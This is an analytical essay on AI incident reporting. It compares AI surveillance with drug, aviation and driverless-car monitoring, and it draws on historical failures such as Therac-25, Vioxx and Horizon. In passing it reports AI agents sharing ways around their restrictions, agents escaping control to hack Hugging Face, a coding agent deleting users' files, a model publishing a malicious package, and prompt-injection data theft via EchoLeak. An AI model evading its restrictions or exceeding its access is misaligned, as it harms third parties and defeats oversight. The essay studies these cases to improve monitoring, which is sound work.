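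The definition has a large exclusion for hijacked agents. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event isn't primarily a control incident. The definition would exclude an attack using EchoLeak, the flaw that let a hidden message extract data from Microsoft's assistant. The exclusion helps investigators distinguish an agent that departs from its task from one that a criminal has hijacked. But a data leak harms the person equally in both cases, and a count of control incidents would omit the hijackings.

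In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for the organisations that train and test agents, not for their victims. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and finds that in about half of them the behaviour reached an outside party. His company presumably gains if potential victims buy more protection, but he is right that when an agent enters a business's system, the business may hold the only record that the agent's developer didn't create.

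National Law Review expects courts to use voluntary practices as a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. NIST plans to revise its general guidance on responding to incidents and to examine how companies should log and share information about AI failures, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Guidance on logging could matter more than a shorter reporting deadline, since a company can't report information it didn't record.

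### Bills in Congress

Several U.S. federal bills would make incident reporting mandatory, but none appears to have become law by December 2026. The most detailed is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June. It would give developers of models designated by the Department of Commerce seven days to report an incident after discovering it. For the most serious cases, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to evade human oversight among the reportable events.

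The wiki posts would have had a fair chance of qualifying under that bill, because the agents were sharing ways around their restrictions. If Commerce had designated the model and OpenAI had discovered the posts on June 21, a report would have been due by June 28. But Commerce would set the detailed thresholds after consulting developers and others, and the bill requires it to avoid unnecessary burdens on industry, so the eventual rule could be much narrower than the list.

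S. 5061, a Senate bill introduced on July 21, would improve the tracking of AI safety and security incidents. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* lists it as still with the Commerce Committee. Also in July, members of both parties introduced the Frontier Act, which would combine incident reporting with independent evaluation, according to Benedetto and Lewis's (2026) *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. Another Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

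A federal law could also reduce what states learn. In September, Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If those included reporting laws, and Congress didn't replace them with an equivalent duty, California and New York would lose a source of information they have barely begun to use. However, President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that existing frameworks differ widely in their deadlines, so companies have a reason to want one national rule even if they dislike its contents.

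### What anyone has filed

As of December 2026, no authority appears to have published how many reports it has received under any scheme in the first table. California's first official figures are due on January 1, 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting annually to the legislature. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* describes the subject of these annual reports as critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The office must review reports from developers but can choose which reports from the public to review, so the count may omit some of the public's reports.

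The best available figures come instead from a lawsuit that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed against OpenAI on November 16. His office alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both numbers are right and describe the same kind of event, OpenAI publicly reported no more than a third of the incidents it had counted.

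Nobody has tested these allegations in court, and the larger number doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, and others may still have been under investigation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit appeared to single it out for something every major AI laboratory has experienced. The Mitiga executive also counted over 80 incidents, but he used published material and included several companies, so his total doesn't confirm Bonta's.

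Bonta's investigators got their count of incidents by questioning OpenAI. SB 53 had not required the company to report even the attack on Hugging Face. California's January report could therefore truthfully list no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though the state sued a developer that year for 80 incidents.

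## Technologies whose clean record hid a hazard

Long before AI companies cited their clean records, other manufacturers cited theirs while their products were injuring people. Inquiries, court cases and later research have shown how a radiation machine, a painkiller, a car part, an accounting system and a piece of internet software each kept a clean record for a different reason.

### Therac-25: a fault that older machines had masked

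The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited began selling it in late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

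An older model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that stopped the beam from firing at a dangerous setting. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of which came from the Therac-20. The older machine's software had a dangerous fault, but the hardware kept it from injuring anyone. At the University of Chicago, the fault tripped fuses and breakers up to three times a week when new students were using the Therac-20, because they edited the settings in unusual ways. The physicist there, Frank Borger, traced the problem to the software only after he had heard about the Therac-25 accidents.

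AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The first known overdose came on June 3, 1985, in Marietta, Georgia. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a normal dose of about 200. After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It never reproduced the failure, but it redesigned the switch and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

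In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. The staff suspected her heating pad, but an X-ray showed that its wires didn't match the stripes. They asked AECL, which replied in February 1986 that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had "apparently been no other instances" like it. AECL already knew about the Hamilton patient. In March a man in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose, and the hospital's physicist says AECL's staff also told him they knew of no such accidents. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later it overdosed another man, and both men later died.

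Each hospital had at most one or two unexplained injuries, and AECL told it that nobody else had any. The machine also displayed too low a dose during an overdose, because the radiation overwhelmed its sensors. American law required manufacturers, but not yet hospitals, to report serious injuries. Leveson and Turner cite a government audit which found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

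After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator repeated her steps until they reproduced the error message. The fault appeared only when someone corrected a mistyped setting very quickly, which the operator had become able to do with practice. The hospital had previously treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. Even with perfect detection, the rule of three would exclude only a risk above 0.6% per patient. Some of those treatments also involved slower typing, so the record could not be used to predict what would happen when operators typed faster.

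Hager found the fault in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine ten months after the first known overdose. Leveson and Turner note that users discovered the machine's problems and forced AECL to respond. The Yakima staff recognised their first patient's striped burns as an overdose only in February 1987, after their machine had injured a second patient.

### Vioxx: extra heart attacks among ordinary ones

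The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In between, the company repeatedly reassured doctors. In May 2001 it issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx", which the FDA later called false and misleading, according to the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills.

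An individual doctor had almost no chance of noticing that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps to Vioxx or a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients per year. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would see about two events in three years instead of one. Older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway, so the extra event would have looked like bad luck. The two groups also had similar rates for the first 18 months of treatment.

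Passive surveillance was also slow to detect the hazard. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examined the World Health Organization's international collection of reports of suspected side effects. The first report of a heart attack with Vioxx as the suspected cause arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. The collection eventually held 2,422 such reports. About 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the risk became public. Doctors and patients had known about the heart attacks but had no reason to suspect the drug.

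Health records might have revealed the risk much sooner. Patadia and colleagues found a strong association in European records from the third quarter of 2000, but didn't correct for other differences between people who took Vioxx and people who didn't. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of that problem by checking whether British patients were more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure than the same patients were in earlier periods. This comparison would have shown the risk within two years of the drug's launch. A second method, which compared patients with similar people who had stayed well, would have taken three. The two methods gave different estimates of the increase in risk (83% in one, 18% in the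 other). Both teams also already knew which harm to look for.

A controlled trial called VIGOR had already given a warning in March 2000. In it, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The favoured explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them. Vioxx stayed on sale for another four and a half years.

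*The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo by a Democratic congressman to party colleagues, draws on more than 20,000 pages of company documents. After the VIGOR trial, Merck told its sales staff to show doctors a card suggesting that Vioxx might be 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. The card left out VIGOR, and Merck later told staff in a bulletin not to bring the trial up.

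Waxman cites an estimate that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks, strokes and other serious complications in the United States. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the worldwide total could be 1.3 million. That figure assumes that all 80 million users faced the same extra risk as people in the placebo trial, who were due to take the drug for three years. Many users must have taken it for much less time, so the figure is probably too high.

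### The General Motors ignition switch: two files that nobody compared

General Motors (GM) fitted some of its small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position and stall the engine. When journalists asked about the stalling in 2005, GM said that drivers could still control the car.

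That was broadly true, but it left out the main danger, which was that moving the switch also cut power to the airbags. GM had complaints about engines cutting out, which its engineers treated as an inconvenience, and separate reports of crashes in which the airbags had not inflated. Neither set of records was secret within the company, but for years the people who studied the crashes did not know that the switch could explain them.

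GM's directors hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee whose members came from different engineering specialties so that someone would recognise when a fault in one part affected another, which was the connection GM needed to make. Another team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park (Insurance Journal, 2014). Valukas concluded that "group after group and committee after committee" had failed to act or acted too slowly (The Vindicator, *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*).

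People outside GM were the first to link the switch to the airbag failures. A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash suggested in 2007 that the switch had disabled the airbags, and GM had a copy of his report. GM's investigators were puzzled because later cars had fewer problems, although the switch's part number had not changed. In 2013 an engineer working for a dead driver's family took apart old and new switches and found that they differed. Somebody at GM had approved a better design in 2006 without changing the part number. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recall grew to 2.6 million cars. Valukas's report covers 11 years of missteps.

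The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of building a legal defence for GM. It argued that the company's reports of deaths and injuries had revealed the defect as early as 2004, and that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety problem. If so, some people at GM knew enough to make the connection and failed to act on it. The car would have looked equally safe in either case to a driver who checked for recalls.

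GM at first linked its faulty ignition switch to 13 deaths. Its compensation fund for victims later accepted claims for 124. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the fund used looser criteria than GM's engineers had, but the fund also invited families to come forward, while GM's count was based on its own files.

### Horizon: software errors that became crimes

The British Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office generally held them liable for shortfalls. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office insisted that the system was robust, and many subpostmasters who called its helpline remember being told that nobody else had the problem.

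Some subpostmasters made up the shortfall from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could open the next morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases, or nearly one a week.

The Post Office recorded many failures of its Horizon software as dishonesty by its staff. This made the failures harder to detect than if it had kept no record, because each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was right. English courts also presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, and subpostmasters had no access to such evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the subpostmasters' lawyers obtained it only many years later, through a lawsuit.

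Defenders of Horizon could truthfully say that it handled millions of transactions a day and nearly always got them right. A system with that record could still ruin hundreds of people. Suppose it falsely showed a serious shortfall at one in 10,000 branches each month. With 12,000 branches, that would be about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 over 15 years. Each affected subpostmaster would probably know only of their own case.

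The pattern emerged when the subpostmasters found each other. In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and others then came forward. Eventually 555 sued the Post Office. In December 2019, about 20 years after the first installations, the High Court ruled that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Someone could have checked much earlier by asking why so many people with no criminal record had apparently started stealing after the Post Office changed its software.

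### Heartbleed: an attack that logs did not record

The OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed was not publicly known for about 25 months, until April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and ask for a copy back. The server returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Ordinary server logs didn't record this exchange because they list page requests, and the exchange took place at a lower level.

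Lecture notes from NYU estimate that between 24% and 55% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable before the disclosure. When the news broke, several companies reassured their users, including the blogging service Tumblr, which wrote that it had "no evidence of any breach". That was presumably accurate, but ordinary logs would not have shown an attack.

Some networks record all their traffic, and these recordings do capture Heartbleed attacks. Researchers searched recordings from four networks and found no attempt to use Heartbleed before April 8, according to SecurityWeek. The first attempt came from a computer at the University of Latvia, 21 hours and 29 minutes after the disclosure.

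How reassuring this is depends on the kind of attack. One of the four networks, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had about 137,000 internet addresses, roughly one in 31,000 of all possible IPv4 addresses. Criminals who tried every address on the internet would certainly have reached it, but an intelligence agency that attacked one chosen bank almost certainly would not have. The recordings also covered less than a third of the 25 months, and Threatpost quotes the researchers' warning that widespread scanning could have happened at other times. LinuxSecurity's *Heartbleed Exploitation* discusses two claims of attacks before the disclosure, one of which may have been a false alarm.

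Heartbleed differs from the other four cases because nobody has established that it caused much harm while it was secret, though most victims of an early attack would have had no way to find out. Soon after it was disclosed, somebody used it to steal about 900 people's identity numbers from Canada's tax agency.

### The same mechanisms in AI

There is good evidence that AI systems have been involved in two of the five mechanisms, but partial or no evidence for the other three.

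| Mechanism | Earlier case | Closest AI case | Does it show the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking: a safeguard hides a fault until someone removes it | Therac-25 | OpenAI's coding agent deleted home folders, mostly where users had given it full access without a sandbox | Partly |
| High background rate: extra cases blend in with common ones | Vioxx | Suicidal crises and psychosis among chatbot users | Not established |
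| Missing link: people record the harm but not its cause | GM switch | PyPI removed a malicious package that Claude had published, apparently without knowing where it came from | Yes |
| Misattribution: someone else gets the blame | Horizon | Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud | Yes |
| No trace: ordinary records don't capture the event | Heartbleed | EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft's assistant | The flaw is real, but no attack is known |

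A sandbox can hide a coding agent's faults, as the locks hid the Therac-20's. If the agent issued the same mistaken command inside a sandbox, the sandbox would probably block it, and the user might see only an error message. OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens, so it is unclear whether sandboxes had been hiding the fault before users lost their files. Developers could find out by counting blocked commands, which correspond to the blown fuses in Chicago. A company about to give its agents more freedom would have good reason to check that count first.

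As with Vioxx, any harm chatbots did to people with mental illness would be hard to notice. Mental illness and chatbot use are both common, so a doctor who sees one more patient in crisis cannot tell whether the crisis would have happened without a chatbot. But the same was true of many drugs that turned out to be harmless. The randomised trials so far have been too short and too small to show whether chatbot users have more crises.

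The Dutch scandal resembles Horizon in that the authorities blamed families for what was partly an algorithm's mistake. But officials, strict laws and a harsh repayment policy also contributed to the Dutch scandal, whereas Horizon itself generated the false shortfalls. In both cases, the many apparent fraudsters on file would have seemed to an auditor to show that the system worked.

The lack of known EchoLeak victims is weak evidence that no attack occurred, unless Microsoft or its customers kept records that would reveal one. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests come closer to showing how a clean record can hide a hazard, because two of the victims learned of them only from Anthropic.

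### Cases chosen because they went wrong

A sceptic could fairly object that these five cases prove little, because they are famous only because their clean records were misleading. A painkiller that seems safe and is safe doesn't prompt an inquiry. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that manufacturers or regulators eventually withdraw about 4% of new drugs over serious side effects that earlier trials missed. Someone who trusted every new drug would therefore be right most of the time, at least about hazards serious enough to lead to a withdrawal.

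The objection is right that these cases can't show how often a clean record hides a hazard. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 new technologies are hazardous, and that 10 of those 30 keep a clean record for years. The 970 harmless ones also have clean records, so only about 1% of the 980 technologies with clean records are hazardous. A collection of case studies would consist entirely of that 1%. Five such cases can show how people are misled by a clean record, but they can't be used to argue that a particular AI system is dangerous because its record is clean.

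In this example, though, a clean record lowers the chance of a hazard only from 3% to 1%, so most of the reassurance comes from hazards being rare to begin with. That is a poor basis for confidence in a new kind of technology, because nobody knows how rare hazards are in it.

Selection also works in the other direction, because the five cases include only hazards that somebody eventually exposed. If the subpostmasters had never met, Horizon might still be considered reliable. The 4% figure for drugs likewise leaves out any harm that nobody has traced to its cause.

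Mobile phones had a clean record that held up. From the 1990s, people worried that radio waves from handsets might cause brain tumours, and phone companies could answer that no harm had been shown. By itself that answer was as weak as Merck's, since tumours occur anyway and may take many years to develop. But Denmark has a national cancer register, which Frei, Poulsen and colleagues (2011) linked to a list of early mobile phone subscribers in *Use of mobile phones and risk of brain tumours*, a study of about 358,000 people. Among men who had subscribed for at least 13 years, the rate of tumours of the brain and nervous system was 1.03 times that of people without a subscription, with a 95% range from 0.83 to 1.27.

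Some people without a subscription used a phone from work, which would make a real difference between the groups look smaller. Few women had subscribed early, so the range for women was 0.41 to 2.04, which did not exclude a doubling. The study also can't exclude tumours that take 30 years to appear. But for men, an increase of a third or more within the period studied would probably have shown up, because the researchers could count tumours among subscribers whether or not anyone had blamed a phone.

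## Surveillance that lets operating data count as evidence

The Danish researchers could test whether mobile phones were linked to tumours because they could compare a list of subscribers with a register of tumours. Several other industries collect operating data in ways that make a lack of known harm informative, at least for some kinds of harm. None of their systems would suit chatbots unchanged, but together they cover most of the gaps in what AI developers now collect.

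### Drugs: waiting for reports and searching records

Most countries ask doctors and patients to report suspected side effects of medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that measured how much this passive system misses. Researchers had searched intensively for side effects, then checked how many had been reported to the authorities. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

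That range implies detection probabilities between 2% and 18%. If a million patients took a drug and nobody reported a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 17 cases per million patients if the detection probability were 18%, and 150 per million if it were 2%. A regulator who assumed that doctors reported every case would calculate an upper bound of 3 per million.

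In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, median under-reporting was still 85%, even though doctors have known for decades that drugs have side effects and have a form for reporting them. A doctor whose patient followed a chatbot's bad advice has no such form, so even a 6% reporting rate may be optimistic for such cases.

The FDA also looks for harm actively, through its Sentinel system. Insurers and health organisations keep their own records in a common format, and the FDA has them run the same analysis on each set. In October 2025 the records covered 138.7 million people whose data were still accumulating, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025). The records include people who took a drug and stayed well, so the FDA can calculate the rate of harm among people who took it.

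Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how operating data counted in a drug's favour. The FDA had restricted alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, because it can damage the bowel by reducing its blood supply. A Sentinel analysis of women who started the drug between 2016 and 2020 found that this damage occurred about as often as the label stated. The FDA lifted the special restrictions based on this result and other evidence. The analysis had a defined harm, a known number of users and an expected rate for comparison.

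Regulators also combine reports with searches. A published report described one baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to examine how often this happened to children on beta-blockers, and then approved new warnings.

Sentinel still can't answer most of the questions the FDA considers using it for. Between 2016 and 2021 the FDA judged it insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, according to Duke University's *16th Annual Sentinel Initiative Public Workshop* (2024). In later years the most common reason was that insurance claims lack clinical details such as laboratory results. For 25 concerns, many of them about cancer, the records didn't cover patients for long enough. For nine, they didn't show which medicines people had bought over the counter. In the case of the man who took ibuprofen with his lithium, the insurer would have a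 record of the prescription and the hospital stay but not of the ibuprofen.

The FDA also checks how well a search identifies the harm. Sentinel had a tested method for finding a rare brain infection in insurance claims, and about 90% of the cases it flagged were real. The FDA still wanted a more precise method for eight safety concerns, which meant either reading medical charts or testing a search on patients with multiple sclerosis, the people who would take the drugs.

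### Aviation: near misses and recorded flights

In 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. People now file around 100,000 reports a year, mostly about events that hurt nobody. The reports are useful for explaining how a mistake came about, but NASA cautions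 that their number isn't a measure of how common a problem is.

Many airlines find some of the events that pilots don't report by analysing the data that their aircraft record on every flight. Software picks out events such as an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up shortly before landing. The airline knows how many flights it examined, so it can calculate the rate of such events and see whether it is rising. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry non-profit, reported in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches, although airline rules generally required it. Few of the pilots who continued and landed safely would have thought to report the approach.

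Flight data can't capture every error. If a pilot mishears an instruction and a colleague corrects the mistake in time, the aircraft flies normally and the software flags nothing, but one of them may report it to NASA. Agreements with pilots' unions usually stop airlines from using the recorded data to punish individual pilots, who would otherwise have a reason to oppose the analysis.

### Driverless cars: a denominator and a comparison

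Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. An amendment in June 2025 gave them five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also exempted some driver-assistance crashes that had been reportable only because a vehicle needed towing, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new rule.

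NHTSA warns against ranking companies by their crash report totals. The reports don't include miles driven, and companies differ in how they learn of crashes. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers have to wait for a customer to complain. A company with better telemetry can therefore look more dangerous.

The order also depends on companies reporting fully and on time. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection,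 which it said it had fixed.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%.

The comparison had to allow for crashes that human drivers never report to the police, because Waymo has to report even minor ones. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Kusano and colleagues multiplied the human rate for injury crashes by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. If Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than this adjusted rate, it would still have 71% fewer than the rate in police reports. They left the human rate for serious injuries unadjusted, which if anything favours the human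 drivers.

Even Waymo's 56.7 million miles were too few to establish anything about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean fewer than one death over that distance. Waymo's figures are strong evidence about injuries because injuries are common enough to count and have also been counted for human drivers.

### AI medical devices: reports without a denominator

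The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports for 823 devices that use AI and found 943 from 2010 to 2023.

Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood-sugar monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. The other 821 devices had 349 between them, so at least 472 had none. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but by the counts in their table, the top four device types account for about 82%. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports. Their manufacturers may be more careful about reporting, but nobody can tell without knowing how often hospitals and patients use each device.

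The reports are also hard to interpret. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and about a third give no date. Both reports classified as deaths concern people who used the blood-sugar monitor, but the available information did not link either death to the device. A system for monitoring hospital patients' heart rates had only two reports, both of a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody suffered serious harm, but the same failure could kill someone.

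Some errors can't appear in such reports at all. Suppose an AI system gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The system is badly wrong, but no single patient's diagnosis proves it, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. To find the error, someone has to collect all 100 predictions and compare them with the diagnoses. A chatbot that is slightly too reassuring about chest pain would have the same kind of fault.

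### What AI developers would have to collect

For a general AI system's clean record to count as evidence, the system would need most of the surveillance that these industries have built separately. The table lists eight requirements, with a working example of each and the closest published practice among AI developers.

| Requirement | Working example | Nearest practice for general AI |
|---|---|---|
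| A known denominator | Patient-years in Sentinel, Waymo's miles | Developers have usage figures but seldom publish them |
| Random samples, reviewed with measured recall | The FDA's chart reviews, which test a search method | Google's staff read some chats, but it publishes no recall |
| Planted test cases | Sentinel's rerun of a known drug risk | Anthropic tested a monitor on three known incidents |
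| Follow-up of outcomes | Hospital claims in Sentinel | Outside researchers' studies of volunteers |
| A comparison group | Human drivers in the same cities | Short randomised trials |
| Near-miss reports with a low threshold | NASA's reporting system | OpenAI's staff can flag suspected incidents |
| Independent access | The FDA runs Sentinel studies, not the drug's maker | METR's agreed investigation of four Anthropic incidents |
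| A stated result that would count against safety | Sentinel's repeated checks for increased risk | No numerical threshold published for live traffic |

The Sentinel rerun in the third row works like planting cases, but it uses a real harm that was already known. The pandemic changed how often people saw a doctor, so in 2023 researchers checked whether a known drug risk still showed up in the data. If a search misses a known harm, then finding no new ones is little evidence that none exist.

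The last requirement makes it harder to explain away bad news. Sentinel can follow a plan written in advance and repeat an analysis as data arrive, until the results suggest either that a risk needs attention or that none does. An AI developer could commit to a statement such as "if more than three audited conversations in a million contain advice that could put someone in hospital, we will withdraw the model from medical questions". Without such a commitment, the developer could raise the number of cases it considers acceptable as more are found.

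No developer is known to meet all eight requirements for ordinary customer traffic. In 2025 NIST held three workshops on why monitoring is difficult, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results along with a review of 87 papers. Participants said that they had no agreed standards to monitor against, that companies had little incentive to report incidents, and that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. They also lacked reliable correct answers to check a system's outputs against, which are needed to measure recall. The NIST report sets no minimum sample or recall.

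### An audit of 375,000 conversations

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous medical advice, and its reviewers catch 80% of such conversations. By the rule of three, adjusted for recall, they must review 3/(0.00001 × 0.8) = 375,000 random conversations and find no such advice.

The developer should probably plan for a larger sample. To make the same claim after finding one case, it would need about 593,000 conversations. The 80% recall is also an estimate. If reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted cases, their true recall on cases like those might be only 75%, which would raise the sample needed when no cases are found from 375,000 to 400,000.

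Even after a successful audit, a service with a billion conversations a day could give as many as 10,000 dangerous answers daily and remain within the limit. The audit would count dangerous answers rather than injuries, and its result would apply only to the conversations the developer sampled from. If customers with zero data retention made up a fifth of the traffic and the sample left them out, the audit would set no limit on dangerous answers in that fifth.

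The cost depends mainly on whether people read every conversation or a language model screens them first. At three minutes each, 375,000 conversations would take people 18,750 hours to read, or about ten person-years. At $100 an hour, that is roughly $1.9 million. If a model read everything first, at two cents a conversation, and passed 1% to people, the cost would fall to about $26,000, plus the cost of writing the planted cases. These prices are all assumptions. The 80% recall must then apply to the model and the human readers combined. If the model catches 85% of cases and people recognise 94% of those, overall recall is about 80%.

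Having a model read the conversations first would also protect privacy, because people would see only 3,750 of them, with names removed. The tools that developers already use to summarise conversations would need to change, because they discard small groups, and a rare harm would show up as one. An audit needs to report only a count, such as "none in 375,000", which doesn't identify anyone.

The same method could cover conversations that the developer isn't allowed to read. If a business customer keeps its own logs, the auditor's software could run on those logs and return only the number of cases, much as insurers run the FDA's analyses on their own records. The customer's staff would have to confirm each flag, and the auditor would have to plant test cases at a sample of customers to check that staff did this properly. Auditors should also combine the counts from many customers, because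 a single case at a small clinic might identify a patient.

Finding out what happened to people would take far more resources. Suppose one user in 1,000 goes to hospital with a medicine-related problem each year, and a chatbot's advice raises that rate by a fifth. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 430,000 users, a similar number of comparable non-users, and permission to check both groups' hospital records. Developers have enough users for that, and they could make the comparison fairer by releasing a new medical feature to a random half of volunteers first.

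### Objections

Users could reasonably regard all this as surveillance, and Rao and colleagues note that monitoring may itself infringe privacy and security. But automated classifiers already scan most conversations on the large services, and a random audit would add very little to that. On a service with a billion conversations a day, it would include about one in 2,700 of a single day's conversations. Researchers should need consent to use health records, however. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, which makes the result less certain but still far more informative than a lack of complaints.

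The largest developers have little reason to object to the expense, but small companies do. A business with 20,000 conversations a year couldn't sample 375,000. If it reviewed every one with 80% recall and found nothing, the upper bound on the problem's rate would be about one in 5,300 conversations. Companies that use the same model for similar work could pool their samples, though the combined result might hide a problem that only one of them has.

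Frequent model changes are a harder problem. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, but a developer may replace a chatbot's model within months. Large services can repeat an audit of answers for each new model because they accumulate 375,000 conversations in minutes. But if an injury takes a year to appear, the model may be replaced before anyone can detect it. Developers could keep some volunteers on an older version for comparison, or study features that persist across models, such as a habit of agreeing with the user, but neither approach would establish whether the newest model is safe.

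Some events are too rare to measure by sampling. Reviewers with the same recall would need 37.5 billion conversations to bound the rate of a catastrophe at one in ten billion. Airlines have this problem with crashes, so they count unstable approaches, which are common enough to measure and can lead to a crash. AI developers could similarly count attempts to evade controls, but they would still have to show how often such attempts lead to something worse, and nobody has the data for that yet.

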